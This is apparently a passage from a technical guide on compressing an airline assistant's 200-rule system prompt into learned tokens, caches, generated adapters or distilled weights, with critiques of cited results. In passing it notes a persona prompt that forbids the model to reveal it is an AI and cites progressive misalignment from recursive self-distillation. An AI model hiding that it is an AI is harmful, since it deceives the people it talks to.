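Dong and colleagues report that the token keeps about 98% of the full prompt's performance. That figure overstates how well the token replaces the prompt when a model already does well without one. A stricter measure is the token's gain over no prompt divided by the full prompt's gain. The table gives this share for four of their eight results.

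| Model and test | No prompt | Full prompt | One token | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, personas | 60.4% | 69.3% | 66.2% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 73.7% | 82.0% | 81.7% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, arithmetic | 42.0% | 43.6% | 43.0% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, personas | 38.8% | 94.5% | 92.9% | 97% |

The token kept at least 97% of the benefit in the other four. The 62% figure means little because the prompt helped by only 1.6 points, but the 65% figure reflects a real loss.

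The prompts were also much shorter than the airline's rule set. The persona prompts averaged about 337 tokens and the arithmetic prompt about 1,584. Only a test of Harry Potter dialogue used prompts of around 3,000 tokens, and the extra length came from example conversations.

These prompts do contain some rules. The persona prompt forbids the model to reveal that it is an AI, and the model still followed this rule in the sample answers that used the token. The arithmetic prompt requires every answer to end with a set phrase. Both rules apply to every reply, like the airline's ban on exclamation marks. Neither test shows whether one vector can hold 200 conditions, most of which must have no effect on a given reply.

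Even if the 98% figure is accurate, it could be too low. Suppose the assistant follows each applicable rule 99% of the time with the full prompt, and 98% as often with the token. With 12 applicable rules and independent errors, the share of fully compliant replies would fall from 89% to about 70%.

The airline can easily check the learned token by using the helper token to have the model recite the rules, then looking for any that are missing or garbled. A complete recitation would be little evidence that the model follows the rules, since a model can recite text that it doesn't act on.

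Dong and colleagues estimate that the savings from using the token offset its training after about 481 requests. The token shortened the wait for the first word by 10% to 23% with the persona prompts and by 28% to 59% with the arithmetic prompt. An operator who already caches the prompt would gain less.

### Training a cache on the whole text

A learned cache can hold more information than a single learned token. It supplies trained keys and values at every layer, for as many positions as the operator chooses. In *Cartridges* (2025), Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues train such caches on texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens. A cache with 1,200 positions would take up a tenth of the space of the airline's rules, and ordinary serving software can load it like a cached prompt.

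Training the cache to predict the text word by word fails in much the same way as the reciting token. The model learned the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but answered other kinds of questions badly. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore developed a procedure called self-study. The software gives the model a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens, and the model writes a question or request about it, then answers. Generic instructions vary the requests, for example by asking for summaries or practical uses of the information. Training then adjusts the cache until the model answers from it as it did with the passage in view.

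A cache's starting values also affect its accuracy. On questions about patient records, a cache that began as random numbers reached 29.9% accuracy, while one that began as the keys and values computed from the text's opening reached 55.3%.

Across the tests, caches performed as well as the full text while using 38.6 times less memory on average. Self-study let a model with a 128,000-token window use a 484,000-token grammar book to translate from Kalamang, a language with few speakers. Training for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors.

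Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on the same material. At about 0.6 GB, the cache scored 4.5 points higher than the adapter on translation. The gap was wider on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to the texts. As the adapter grew from 0.15 GB to 1.06 GB, the model's accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With a cache of up to 0.96 GB, it fell only to 54.3%. This is probably because a cache has little effect when nothing in it is relevant, while an adapter changes the computation for every token. This favours caches for the airline, whose assistant needs its other abilities as well as the rules.

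Self-study would need two changes to work for rules. First, the model should see all the rules when it answers, rather than one short passage that may leave out an exception or overriding rule. It might otherwise learn to settle a gold member's complaint generously because the refund limit was in another passage. The airline can show the model all 200 rules every time because their 12,000 tokens fit in most context windows. Second, the practice requests should be customer messages, since a model that can explain the tone rule may still fail to apply it.

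### One cache or many

A single cache for the whole rule set is inconvenient when rules change. An alternative is to train one for each section and load several together. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this with pairs of company reports. Without further training, the model answered questions about both companies better with both caches loaded than with either one alone.

Larger combinations work less well. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained a cache for each of 20 patients and asked multiple-choice questions about the patients.

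| How they trained the caches | Only the right cache loaded | All 20 loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 73.6% | 26.0% |
| Together, with up to 10 active at a time | 78.9% | 56.4% |
| Together, with up to 20 active at a time | 79.0% | 77.8% |

The model scored 37.5% with no records, so loading 20 separately trained caches was worse than loading nothing. Joint training solved this by adding other patients' caches to a quarter of the training examples, so the model learned to find the right cache among several. If the airline splits its rules into 15 caches, it should train them together and test them in the combinations it will load in real conversations.

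How far a text can be compressed depends on its content. For technical support notes, caches 100 times smaller than the text worked as well as the full text. For financial reports full of tables, accuracy fell from 66.8% with the full text to 62.7% at twofold compression, 45.0% at twentyfold and 23.0% at a hundredfold. The airline's baggage rule, with its routes, weights and prices, is more like the financial reports. Hardalov and colleagues also found that the original self-study questions were mostly about prose and rarely about figures in tables. They had a stronger model write 20 varied questions at a time, which improved coverage. The airline could generate messages for each entry in its rule list instead, including cases on both sides of every limit.

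A search can select caches as well as text. On the patient records, Hardalov and colleagues used 2,673 tokens' worth of caches to match the best result from retrieved text, which took 9,860 tokens. But the cache sits before the conversation, so loading a new one partway through, such as when a customer moves from baggage to refunds, means processing the whole conversation again.

Half an hour of training may be too slow for rules that change often. *Still* (O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network once for each model, and that network can then compress the cache of any new text in a single pass. With the cache for 256,000 tokens compressed a hundredfold, a model answered 40.7% of questions correctly, compared with 55% with the full cache and 22% without the text. The compressed cache therefore kept 57% of the full cache's improvement over having no text.

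### Writing an adapter in one pass

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Here, it takes a text and generates a LoRA adapter for the language model. Training the hypernetwork takes a lot of time and compute, but it happens only once. The hypernetwork can then generate an adapter for each new text in a single pass, without further training.

Charakorn's team published an early version, Text-to-LoRA, in 2025. It turns a task description into an adapter, but proved poor at storing the contents of documents. Their Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, stores them better. The base model reads the text, and the hypernetwork uses eight trained queries to extract useful information from the activations at each layer. Each query's result becomes one row of the thin matrix $A$ and one column of $B$, giving an adapter of rank 8. The software splits texts longer than 8,000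 tokens into parts (the airline's rules would make two) and stacks the resulting adapters into one of higher rank.

The hypernetwork $H$ learns from a large collection of texts and questions. For each text $c$, it generates an adapter $H(c)$, and training reduces the difference between the model's answers with the adapter and its answers with the text in its context window.

On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, Charakorn and colleagues report that the model with a generated adapter reached 82.5% of the performance it had with the passage in its prompt. On long documents from 2WikiMultihopQA, where a question needs facts from several places, the figure was 85.7%, and generating the adapter took 0.2 seconds. Training a separate adapter for each document on 25 generated questions took nearly eight minutes and reached 74.5%. The researchers expect separate training to overtake the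 hypernetwork with hundreds or thousands of questions. For a rule set that changes a few times a year, the airline has time for the slower method.

Two of their other tests come closer to following rules, and a baggage quote needs the skills that both measure. ROPES requires applying a general statement in a passage to a new situation. The adapter kept 90.6% of performance on it, but many of the questions have only two plausible answers, so guessing also scores well. DROP requires counting, sorting or calculating with details from a passage, and the adapter kept 65.5%.

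Charakorn and colleagues also tried putting the question into the adapter and leaving the document in the prompt, a rough test of whether an adapter can hold instructions rather than facts. The answers contained 58.7% of the expected words, compared with 18.5% when the model had no document. But only 4.4% of the words in the answers were expected ones, because the answers were long and rambling. The hypernetwork had been trained on documents, so one made for instructions might do better. The researchers call safety and alignment prompts prime candidates for storing in an adapter, but their experiments concern facts.

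They also suspect that the hypernetwork learns to assume every question relates to the stored text. That assumption would harm the airline, because 188 of its 200 rules don't apply to a typical request.

### SHINE and longer rule sets

*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger bottleneck between the text and the adapter. The model reads the text followed by 148 trained memory tokens, and a small network converts the tokens' activations into adapter weights. Information can flow between all the layers in both directions, so the adapter weights for an early layer can depend on activations from a later one.

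SHINE scored 55.6 on questions about short passages, compared with 69.4 when the passage was in the prompt and 23.2 with neither the passage nor an adapter, so it kept 70% of the benefit of including the text. Producing an adapter took 0.3 seconds. Performance declined over conversations of 15 questions, which matters for support assistants. The researchers attribute the decline to the growing conversation, because SHINE was not trained on long ones.

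The standard version accepts at most 1,150 tokens, or about 19 of the airline's rules. A variant for longer texts reads them in pieces and was trained on texts of up to 18,000 tokens. It kept 85% of the text's benefit when summarising meetings, but only 20% on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine specific facts, which it also needs when applying rules.

### LatentSkill: adapters for procedures

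The most relevant test for rules comes from *LatentSkill* (2026), which turns written procedures into adapters. Its hypernetwork has the same design as SHINE's. It was trained first to reproduce and complete about 171,000 skill documents, then on 737 recordings of a stronger model carrying out tasks.

On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the assistant completed 74.3% of tasks with the adapter and 52.9% with the same procedure in its prompt. In new surroundings, the figures were 69.4% and 56.0%. The prompted assistant was at a disadvantage because it had not learned from the recordings. But when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model on them and kept the procedure in the prompt, it completed only 53.6%.

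The averages don't show that the prompted procedure did better on some tasks. On tasks that involved cleaning an object, it scored 7 points higher in familiar surroundings and nearly 10 points higher in new ones.

These results show that an adapter can guide a model through a sequence of steps. They are weaker evidence that the model will follow rules, because an assistant passes if it completes the task, even if it does something forbidden along the way. The training covered only eight procedures, and the test assumed that the right one was already loaded. The airline would have to choose a procedure for each request, with the same risk of picking the wrong one as when it loads rules as text.

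*vSFT* (2026) emphasises a practical advantage of generated adapters, which is that the operator can store and edit the source as ordinary text and produce a new adapter when needed. For the airline, changing the €300 limit would mean editing one line, rerunning the hypernetwork and then doing the usual tests ("Changing the rules after they are installed").

### Merging adapters

A request for a baggage fee refund involves two sections of the rule set. If each section has its own adapter, the simplest way to use both is to add the adapters together. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent Merger* with adapters for short SQuAD passages. The table gives scores out of 100 for a model using one combined adapter to answer questions about all the passages.

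| Passages combined | Doc-to-LoRA, added | Doc-to-LoRA, learned merging | SHINE, added | SHINE, learned merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 66.8 | 66.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 30.9 | 50.7 | 12.2 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 22.9 | 29.8 | 0.0 | about 40 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 30 to 32 |

Adding generated adapters together fails because they are too similar. Yang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.888 between SHINE's adapters for different passages, where 1 would mean the same direction. At that similarity, the sum of ten adapters is about 9.5 times as large as a single adapter, which is enough to disrupt the model. Dividing the sum by ten restores the size but shrinks the part specific to each passage. Adapters from ordinary fine-tuning had similarities of at most 0.025.

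The learned method merges the passages earlier. It averages the hypernetwork's internal representations of them and adds a trained correction before producing an adapter. This works better, but Doc-to-LoRA's score still drops 16 points with only two passages. With ten passages, SHINE's score is not far above the 22.0 that its developers measured on SQuAD for the same base model with no passage.

Yang and colleagues tested only question answering, and did not test passages that contradict each other. Rules conflict by design, since the refund limit exists partly to override rules about goodwill, and the merging method does not give one text priority over another. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) introduces a benchmark with conflicting statements and chains of two or three reasoning steps, which would be a better test of whether merging works for rules.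 Until there is good evidence on how merging handles conflicts, the airline should generate one adapter from all the rules that can apply together, with their priorities written out, instead of merging several.

### Rules that contradict the model's habits

An adapter can also fail to override what the model learned in its original training. *The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) tested Doc-to-LoRA on documents that contradict well-known facts, such as one announcing that the capital of the United Kingdom had moved to Birmingham. The model usually still answered London.

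Their explanation compares two margins. Before choosing a word, a model gives each candidate a score. Let $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ be the lead that the old answer has over the new one without the adapter, and $\Delta_{\text{adapter}}$ the amount by which the adapter shifts the scores towards the new answer. The document wins only if

$$\Delta_{\text{adapter}} > \Delta_{\text{prior}} .$$

When a document contradicts a fact the model learned in training, the model favors the old answer more strongly the more often that fact appeared. The adapter shifts the model toward the new answer by about the same amount regardless, because the hypernetwork trained on documents without such contradictions and never learned to produce larger shifts. Across 194 conflicts, the model favored the new answer 68% of the time when its prior belief was weak and 16% when it was strong.

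Cheng and colleagues address this by multiplying the adapter's weights in the layers where they are already largest, with a bigger multiplier when the base model is confident of its own answer. For the most firmly established facts, accuracy rose by about 25 points with Gemma-2B, to 71.0%, and by about 19 points with Mistral-7B, to 72.5%. The change didn't harm recall of new facts. For moderately established facts, the stronger adapter beat text retrieval by 18 points, so retrieved text doesn't always override a model's prior knowledge either.

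Cheng and colleagues tested facts, but the same may be true of habits. The airline mostly needs rules for cases where the model would otherwise do something else. If a model tends to write cheerful replies with exclamation marks, or to promise an upset customer a full refund, rules against doing so may be less likely to survive conversion. A rule that matches the model's habits will appear to survive even if the adapter contains nothing about it. The average score over all 200 rules could therefore be high even if the rules the airline most needs are failing.

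Increasing the strength could also make a rule influence replies it doesn't apply to, so a refund rule might affect replies in which nobody asked for a refund. Cheng and colleagues' trigger wouldn't prevent this, because it detects whether the model is confident, not whether a rule's condition holds.

### A trial with the airline's rules

The tone rule is the best candidate for a first trial because it applies often, rarely changes and contains no prices. Its closest published equivalent is the persona test, where a single token did well in most cases. The airline could put this and its other behavioural rules into a learned token or cache and leave the refund and baggage rules as text. It should include the text rules in the prompt during training so that the model learns to use them alongside the token or cache. In Charakorn and colleagues' tests on two sets of long documents, a model with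 an adapter did slightly better when it could also read the text, so the two forms don't necessarily interfere.

The airline can then run the baseline messages three times, once with no behavioural rules, once with their full text and once with the replacement. For each rule, the difference between the first two runs shows how much the text helps, and the third shows how much of that help remains. If the text doesn't change how well the model follows a rule, the trial can't show whether the replacement contains that rule. The airline should include long conversations, where SHINE's performance declined, and requests to which none of the converted rules apply, where Doc-to-LoRA's assumption about relevance would cause problems.

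The refund and baggage rules should stay in the prompt unless a separate trial shows that the replacement keeps their limits, exceptions and priorities. The whole cached rule set costs $120 a day, so moving these rules out would save only part of that, and one excessive refund could cancel out several days of savings.

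## Training the model to behave as if it had the prompt

The training method that produces a learned token or cache can also be used to change the model's weights, which is called context distillation. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the rules in its prompt. A second copy, the student, receives only the customer's message, and training adjusts its weights (or an adapter) until it responds as the teacher does. The airline then runs the student without the rules in its prompt.

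### From a prompt to training data

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation, using a prompt of 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. They explain that fine-tuning a model on the text of the prompt isn't enough. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt will almost certainly continue with 64, but a model fine-tuned on that list learns only that such lists are common, so it doesn't start with 64. Similarly, fine-tuning on the text of the airline's rules would make the assistant more likely to write rules, not necessarily to follow them. Context distillation worked nearly as well as the prompt in most of their tests, although people comparing the two preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

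Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, turned this into a general procedure. For the airline, it would work as follows.

1. Collect or write customer messages. They need no model answers.
2. Give the teacher the rules and a message. It writes a reply, and the software records the probability it gave to each possible next token.
3. Give the student the same message without the rules, or with only a short identifier for them.
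4. Adjust the student's weights so that its probabilities for each token of the reply move towards the teacher's.

On ten language tasks, the student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after. The teacher, which had instructions and examples in its prompt, scored 43.4. The student therefore gained 75% of the prompt's benefit while using 11 times fewer tokens.

The teacher can also reason step by step while the student learns to give only the final answer. Snell and colleagues taught a small model to add eight-digit numbers this way, and its accuracy without written steps rose from 0% to 95%. A larger, general-purpose model improved only from 1% to 17%. Letting the student keep writing out the steps is safer for the baggage rule, which involves four decisions in a row.

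An ordinary fine-tuning service accepts only finished replies, so the student is trained on the words the teacher produced, without the probabilities the teacher assigned to other words. This still works, but the training signal is noisier. Anthropic has a related method that removes the instructions after sampling replies ("Training on documents that explain the rules").

### Measuring the difference between teacher and student

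Training needs a number for how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible next tokens $v$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)} .$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. It is called the forward KL when the teacher is $P$ and the reverse KL when the student is $P$.

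Suppose a reply has reached the end of a sentence and only two tokens are possible. The teacher, whose prompt bans exclamation marks, gives 99% to a full stop and 1% to an exclamation mark. The student gives them 60% and 40%. Then

$$\text{forward: } 0.99\ln\tfrac{0.99}{0.60} + 0.01\ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.40} \approx 0.496 - 0.037 = 0.46,$$

$$\text{reverse: } 0.60\ln\tfrac{0.60}{0.99} + 0.40\ln\tfrac{0.40}{0.01} \approx -0.300 + 1.476 = 1.18 .$$

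The reverse form penalises the student more heavily here because the student often does something the teacher almost never does. The forward form is larger when the student rarely does something the teacher often does. For example, if the teacher begins 40% of replies about delays with "Sorry" and the student only 1%, the forward KL is 1.18 and the reverse 0.46. Reverse KL therefore suits prohibitions, which is why *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses it to train models on safety policies. The choice matters only while the student differs from the teacher, because both forms are zero when the two match.

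### Learning from the student's own replies

In the original method, the student practises on replies that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own words, including its own mistakes, and it has had no practice at that. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, address it by having the student write the practice replies. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training. Write $x$ for the customer's message, $c$ for the rules, $y$ for the student's reply and $n$ for its length in tokens. Let $S$ and $T$ stand for the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token. At position $t$, after the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, the reverse KL between them is

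$$d_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The loss for one reply is the average

$$L = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n},$$

and training reduces the mean of $L$ over all the practice messages.

The student answers without the rules. The teacher then processes the same reply with the rules in its prompt, and the loss compares the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities at every position. If the student tends to write "I can refund the full €500", training lowers the probability of the words that lead to that promise. Training also teaches the student to recover after making it, for example by adding that a colleague must approve the payment first. Replies written by a teacher that follows the rules would seldom contain such a mistake.

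Ye and colleagues tested the method on two system prompts, one for answering medical questions and one for detecting offensive text. Each student learned from a frozen teacher of the same size, training on at most 6,400 replies. In the table, the column for the prompted model gives accuracy with the rules in the prompt, and the other columns give accuracy without them.

| Model and task | No prompt | Prompted | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
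|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities than ordinary distillation. When Ye and colleagues trained a student on-policy with the safety prompt, its score on medical questions stayed about the same, and was about 4 points higher than that of a student trained by ordinary distillation. After training on notes about a simple game, on-policy students scored 67.1% on a general test of following instructions, compared with 65.1% after ordinary distillation and 67.3% before training.

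These results are less relevant to the airline than they look. The medical prompt is a single paragraph telling the model to be knowledgeable, careful and clear, and the safety prompt has five general guidelines. Neither resembles 200 rules with conditions and exceptions. The trained models' scores are also inflated because they are averages over the three training checkpoints that did best on the test questions. With 500 questions per test, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The two methods differ both in the direction of the KL divergence and in which model writes the replies, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in scores comes from using the student's own replies.

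The teacher should stay frozen. When Ye and colleagues let it change along with the student, accuracy on medical questions was 50.0%, compared with 56.8% for a frozen teacher, and training sometimes became unstable. Using each new student as the next teacher also risks progressive misalignment, even when the distillation is benign (*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, 2026). The student's replies may not need to be regenerated throughout training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that replies sampled once, before training starts, often work better, and they are simpler to produce.

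### Behaviour the student never shows

On-policy training is less suited to unusual rules, because a student that never does what a rule requires gives the teacher little chance to reinforce it. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) grouped maths problems by how often the student solved them before training. On-policy distillation did better than training on the teacher's replies when the student already solved the problems more than 60% of the time. On problems the student had failed in all 128 attempts, on-policy distillation barely helped, while training on the teacher's replies brought a large improvement.

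They also taught a model invented facts with answers of 4 to 32 tokens. Training on the teacher's replies worked quickly at every length, but the on-policy student learned the longer answers later, because it had to produce the beginning of an answer before it could get useful guidance on the rest. A student that has never mentioned gold status in a baggage quote would face the same problem with the €40 fee. Hao and colleagues solve this by keeping the student's reply up to the point where it goes wrong, having the teacher rewrite only the faulty passage, and training on that passage. This method averaged 48.0% on eight maths tests, compared with 42.4% for the best alternative.

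Averaging the loss over the whole reply also dilutes the penalty for a single error. One forbidden exclamation mark with a reverse KL of 1.18 adds less than 0.01 to the average for a 150-token reply. *DUET* (2026), a method for teaching prohibitions, identifies this as a weakness of ordinary on-policy training. It also notes that a teacher given a reply that has already gone wrong may go wrong too. DUET adds a second, negative teacher with the same weights. Where the two teachers' predictions differ, training pushes the student towards the first teacher and away from the negative one. This improved both refusals of forbidden requests and answers to legitimate ones.

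### Why students can beat their teacher

The Llama-3.2-3B student gained 16.9 points on medical questions, compared with 7.0 from the prompt it was trained to imitate, or 241% of the prompt's benefit by the measure used for learned tokens. This is odd because a student shouldn't outperform the teacher it imitates. Snell and colleagues treated the teacher's score as a general upper limit, and *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) listed that limit as a drawback of the method.

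Ye and colleagues partly attribute a similar result with distilled notes to the student practising on many training questions that the prompted model never saw. In October 2026, Hao and colleagues ran experiments that suggest another explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B on competition maths by on-policy distillation, but changed what the teacher had in its prompt.

| What the teacher had in its prompt | Average gain on three maths tests |
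|---|---|
| "Brief": reduce unnecessary reasoning and answer quickly | 17.5 points |
| "Decisive": commit to one approach and don't restart | 16.9 points |
| The correct solution to each problem | 10.6 points |
| "Critical": question every step and consider alternatives | 1.7 points |

Two instructions with no mathematical content did more good than the correct solutions. Solutions to other problems, and even wrong solutions, also brought substantial gains. The instructions that helped most made the teacher more certain of its next token, which Hao and colleagues measured as a fall in entropy,

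$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v) .$$

Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out and low when one token has most of the probability. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. If training makes it give its most common answer 90% of the time, its score on that question rises by 30 points, although it has learned nothing new. Hao and colleagues show that larger falls in entropy generally accompany larger gains, which suggests but doesn't establish that the falls cause the gains.

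*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) trained models to translate sentences into formal logic. It found that generic instructions aimed at the student's usual mistakes improved the student's results without hurting its performance on other tasks, as showing the teacher full answers did.

A higher score therefore doesn't prove that a student has learned the rules. The airline can check by training a second student the same way, except that its teacher gets only an instruction to be brief and decisive. If both students handle refunds equally well, the rule text contributed nothing. The best test cases are those where a sensible guess would be wrong, because a student can't work out that a second bag costs €60 just by being decisive.

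*Harness-Zero* (2026) makes a similar check for each behaviour separately. It selects tasks on which the original model shows a behaviour only when it has the instructions, then counts how often the trained model shows that behaviour without them. In spreadsheet work, the trained model inspected the file before editing it in all 32 such tasks but put matching keys into a common format in only 6 of 10, a difference that an overall score would have hidden.

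### Training the teacher as well

The methods so far train only the student. *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) trains both the teacher and the student, each with its own adapter on a frozen base model. The teacher reads a document and writes several sets of answers to practice questions about it. Each set is used to train a separate small "memory adapter" that stores the document's content. The student then answers new questions using that memory adapter together with its own adapter. The student earns a reward for correct answers, and the teacher earns a reward for each set based on how well the student did with the resulting memory adapter. This trains the teacher to write answers that teach well and the student to use what the memory adapters contain.

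With Qwen3.5-4B, the version that trains both roles at once raised the average score from 23.4 to 44.2 on new questions from the two training datasets, and from 30.1 to 47.2 on eight other datasets. The untrained model with the document in its prompt scored 46.7 on the training datasets and 42.5 on the others. Training only the student, which takes much less compute, raised the scores to 34.6 and 41.8. The version that trains the roles in turn took less than an hour on eight GPUs for each round of student training and about eleven hours for each round of teacher training.

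Some of the improvement has little to do with the documents. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and the student lost 2 points for an unfinished or empty answer. Its average reward at the start was about −0.86, so at least 43% of its answers then must have been unfinished or empty. Learning to finish in time would raise any student's score, much as the instruction to be brief raised scores for Hao and colleagues.

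Yan and colleagues ran their tests on factual documents and rewarded answers for sharing words with a reference answer. That reward would work poorly for rules, because "the second bag is free" and "the second bag is not free" share nearly all their words. The airline would instead have to reward the student for passing the checks in its rule list. It would also have to pay for the training to install a single rule set, whereas a company with hundreds of documents could spread the cost across them.

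### Choosing the training requests

The student learns only from the requests it practises on, and ordinary customer messages contain few examples of rare rules. A rule that applies to one request in 2,000 will appear about five times in 10,000 natural requests. If 20 of the airline's rules are that rare, there is a 13% chance that at least one never appears. A person or a model therefore has to write extra requests that involve the rare rules.

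Each rule needs training requests that trigger it and similar ones that don't. For example, "You cancelled my flight and I want my €450 back" meets the exception to the refund limit, but "I cancelled my flight and I want my €450 back" does not. Without the second kind, the student may learn to refund the full fare whenever a message mentions a cancellation.

Snell and colleagues demonstrated this kind of shortcut. They trained a model to perform one of four tasks depending on a number in its prompt, then reassigned the numbers and trained it again. When each number appeared only with the kind of text its task normally used, the model's choice of task depended mostly on the text. Given the wrong number, it still scored 61% on the task that normally went with the text. When they trained it on every combination of number and text, that score fell to 16%, and accuracy with the right number stayed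 about the same.

The airline could start with 20 triggering requests and 20 near misses for each of its 200 rules, or 8,000 requests in total, and add 2,000 ordinary messages so that the student is also trained on conversations where most rules don't apply. If the teacher's prompt contains all 200 rules each time, the 10,000 requests include 120 million tokens of rule text. At the price assumed earlier, that text costs $120 without caching, as much as using the cached prompt for one day.

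A model asked to write requests tends to repeat itself. Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026) found in *SIEVE* that chat models kept choosing nearly the same combinations of rules. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, chose more varied ones. The airline can also count how often each rule has come up and ask for more requests about the neglected ones. Variety matters more when there are fewer training replies. With 4,096 replies, Asawa and colleagues got better results from 4,096 different requests than from 512 requests with eight replies each. With 8,192 replies, 1,024 requests with eight replies each did slightly better than 8,192 different requests.

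For the rarest rules, the airline should train the student on replies the teacher wrote, at least at first, because the student is unlikely to produce the right behaviour on its own.

### When the teacher breaks a rule

A student also copies its teacher's mistakes. Even if the teacher follows each rule 99% of the time, about 1,100 of its 10,000 replies will break at least one. Occasional slips do limited harm, since the student sees the right behaviour far more often. Consistent misreadings do more harm. For example, if the teacher always treats a long delay as a cancellation, the student will learn to do the same.

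When the teacher writes the replies, the airline can run each one through its guards and have the teacher try again if it fails. If the teacher gets a baggage quote right 60% of the time, four independent attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one correct quote. On-policy training has no teacher replies to discard, so the airline has to filter the requests instead. PolicyAlign trains on a filtered set of requests. The airline could have the teacher answer each request a few times and keep only the requests it reliably gets right. But this would remove many of the hardest cases, including most of those with nested conditions, so staff should count how many requests remain for each rule.

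It is better to show the teacher fewer rules, because this makes it more accurate. Asawa and colleagues first have a model check every rule against the request, then show the teacher only the rules that apply. They tested this with 30 discount rules for a shop, where the student had to calculate the price of a shopping cart without seeing the rules.

| Training requests | Rules shown to the teacher | Correct prices |
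|---|---|---|
| 3 examples | All 30 | 3% |
| About 8,000, written by a model | All 30 | 30% |
| About 8,000, written by a model | Only those that apply | 36% |

Showing the teacher only the applicable rules helped more than using requests from the program that generated the test. With 4,096 of that program's requests and a teacher that saw all 30 rules, the student scored 27.1%. With the same number of model-written requests and a teacher that saw only the applicable rules, it scored 34.0%. Since nobody could guess the discounts, these results are better evidence than the medical ones that distillation can teach a model specific rules. Even so, the best students got more than 60% of the prices wrong. The method also depends on a capable model. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 4.5% with the rules in its prompt and 3.4% after training.

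The student can also learn rules that don't fit in the context window together if the teacher sees one part of the rule set at a time. Snell and colleagues add up the losses from several teacher prompts, so one student learns from all of them. As in a search, the selection may leave out an overriding rule, so the airline should check all 200 rules against each request and include any that override the ones it selects. This check can take longer than a live search because no customer is waiting.

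The rule selection doesn't have to be perfect. *Rule-Guided Language Model Alignment for Text Generation Management in Industrial Use Cases* describes training a model for car-repair advice on replies produced with a simplified selection of safety rules, which left some replies without a rule they needed. The trained model still did better than applying the same selection directly. If the teacher keeps failing on a request even when given the right rules, the airline has to supply the correct solution itself ("Fine-tuning on worked cases").

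## Fine-tuning on worked cases

The airline can supply correct solutions as worked cases. Each one contains a customer's request, the records needed to answer it, reasoning that applies the right rules, and the correct outcome. It includes a short identifier for the rule set instead of its text.

### A training case for the baggage rule

In this case, a gold member wants to take a second bag on an international flight.

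| Part | Content | Does the model learn to write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Apply airline policy #A200." | No |
| Request | "I'm flying to Toronto on Friday with one suitcase booked. What would a second one cost? It weighs 26 kg." | No |
| Action | Look up the booking and the customer's status | Yes |
| Result | Economy ticket, international flight, one checked bag, gold status | No |
| Reasoning | "The flight is international and this is the second bag, which normally costs €60. Gold members take it free up to 23 kg and pay €40 above that. It weighs 26 kg, so the fee is €40." | Yes |
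| Reply | "The second bag will cost €40, because it weighs more than 23 kg." | Yes |

Training minimises the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t \in R} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $R$ contains only the positions in the action, the reasoning and the reply. The model reads the other parts without learning to write them. Otherwise it would practise making up booking records, which should only ever come from the booking system.

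Like the requests for distillation, this case needs near misses, each with one fact changed. At 23 kg the bag is free, without gold status it costs €60, and on a domestic flight it costs €30. The rule does not cover a business-class ticket.

A program can sample bookings and compute each fee, and a model can then write the request and the reasoning. The airline should discard any case where the reasoning leads to a different fee from the program's. No program can compute the right wording for the tone rule, so people have to check the examples for that rule.

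### The policy identifier

Liu and colleagues put a short policy identifier, such as "#A200", in the prompt instead of the rules. A routing or search system chooses the identifier for each request. A wrong choice does the same damage as loading the wrong section of a rule set, and it is harder to spot because the log contains an identifier instead of readable rules.

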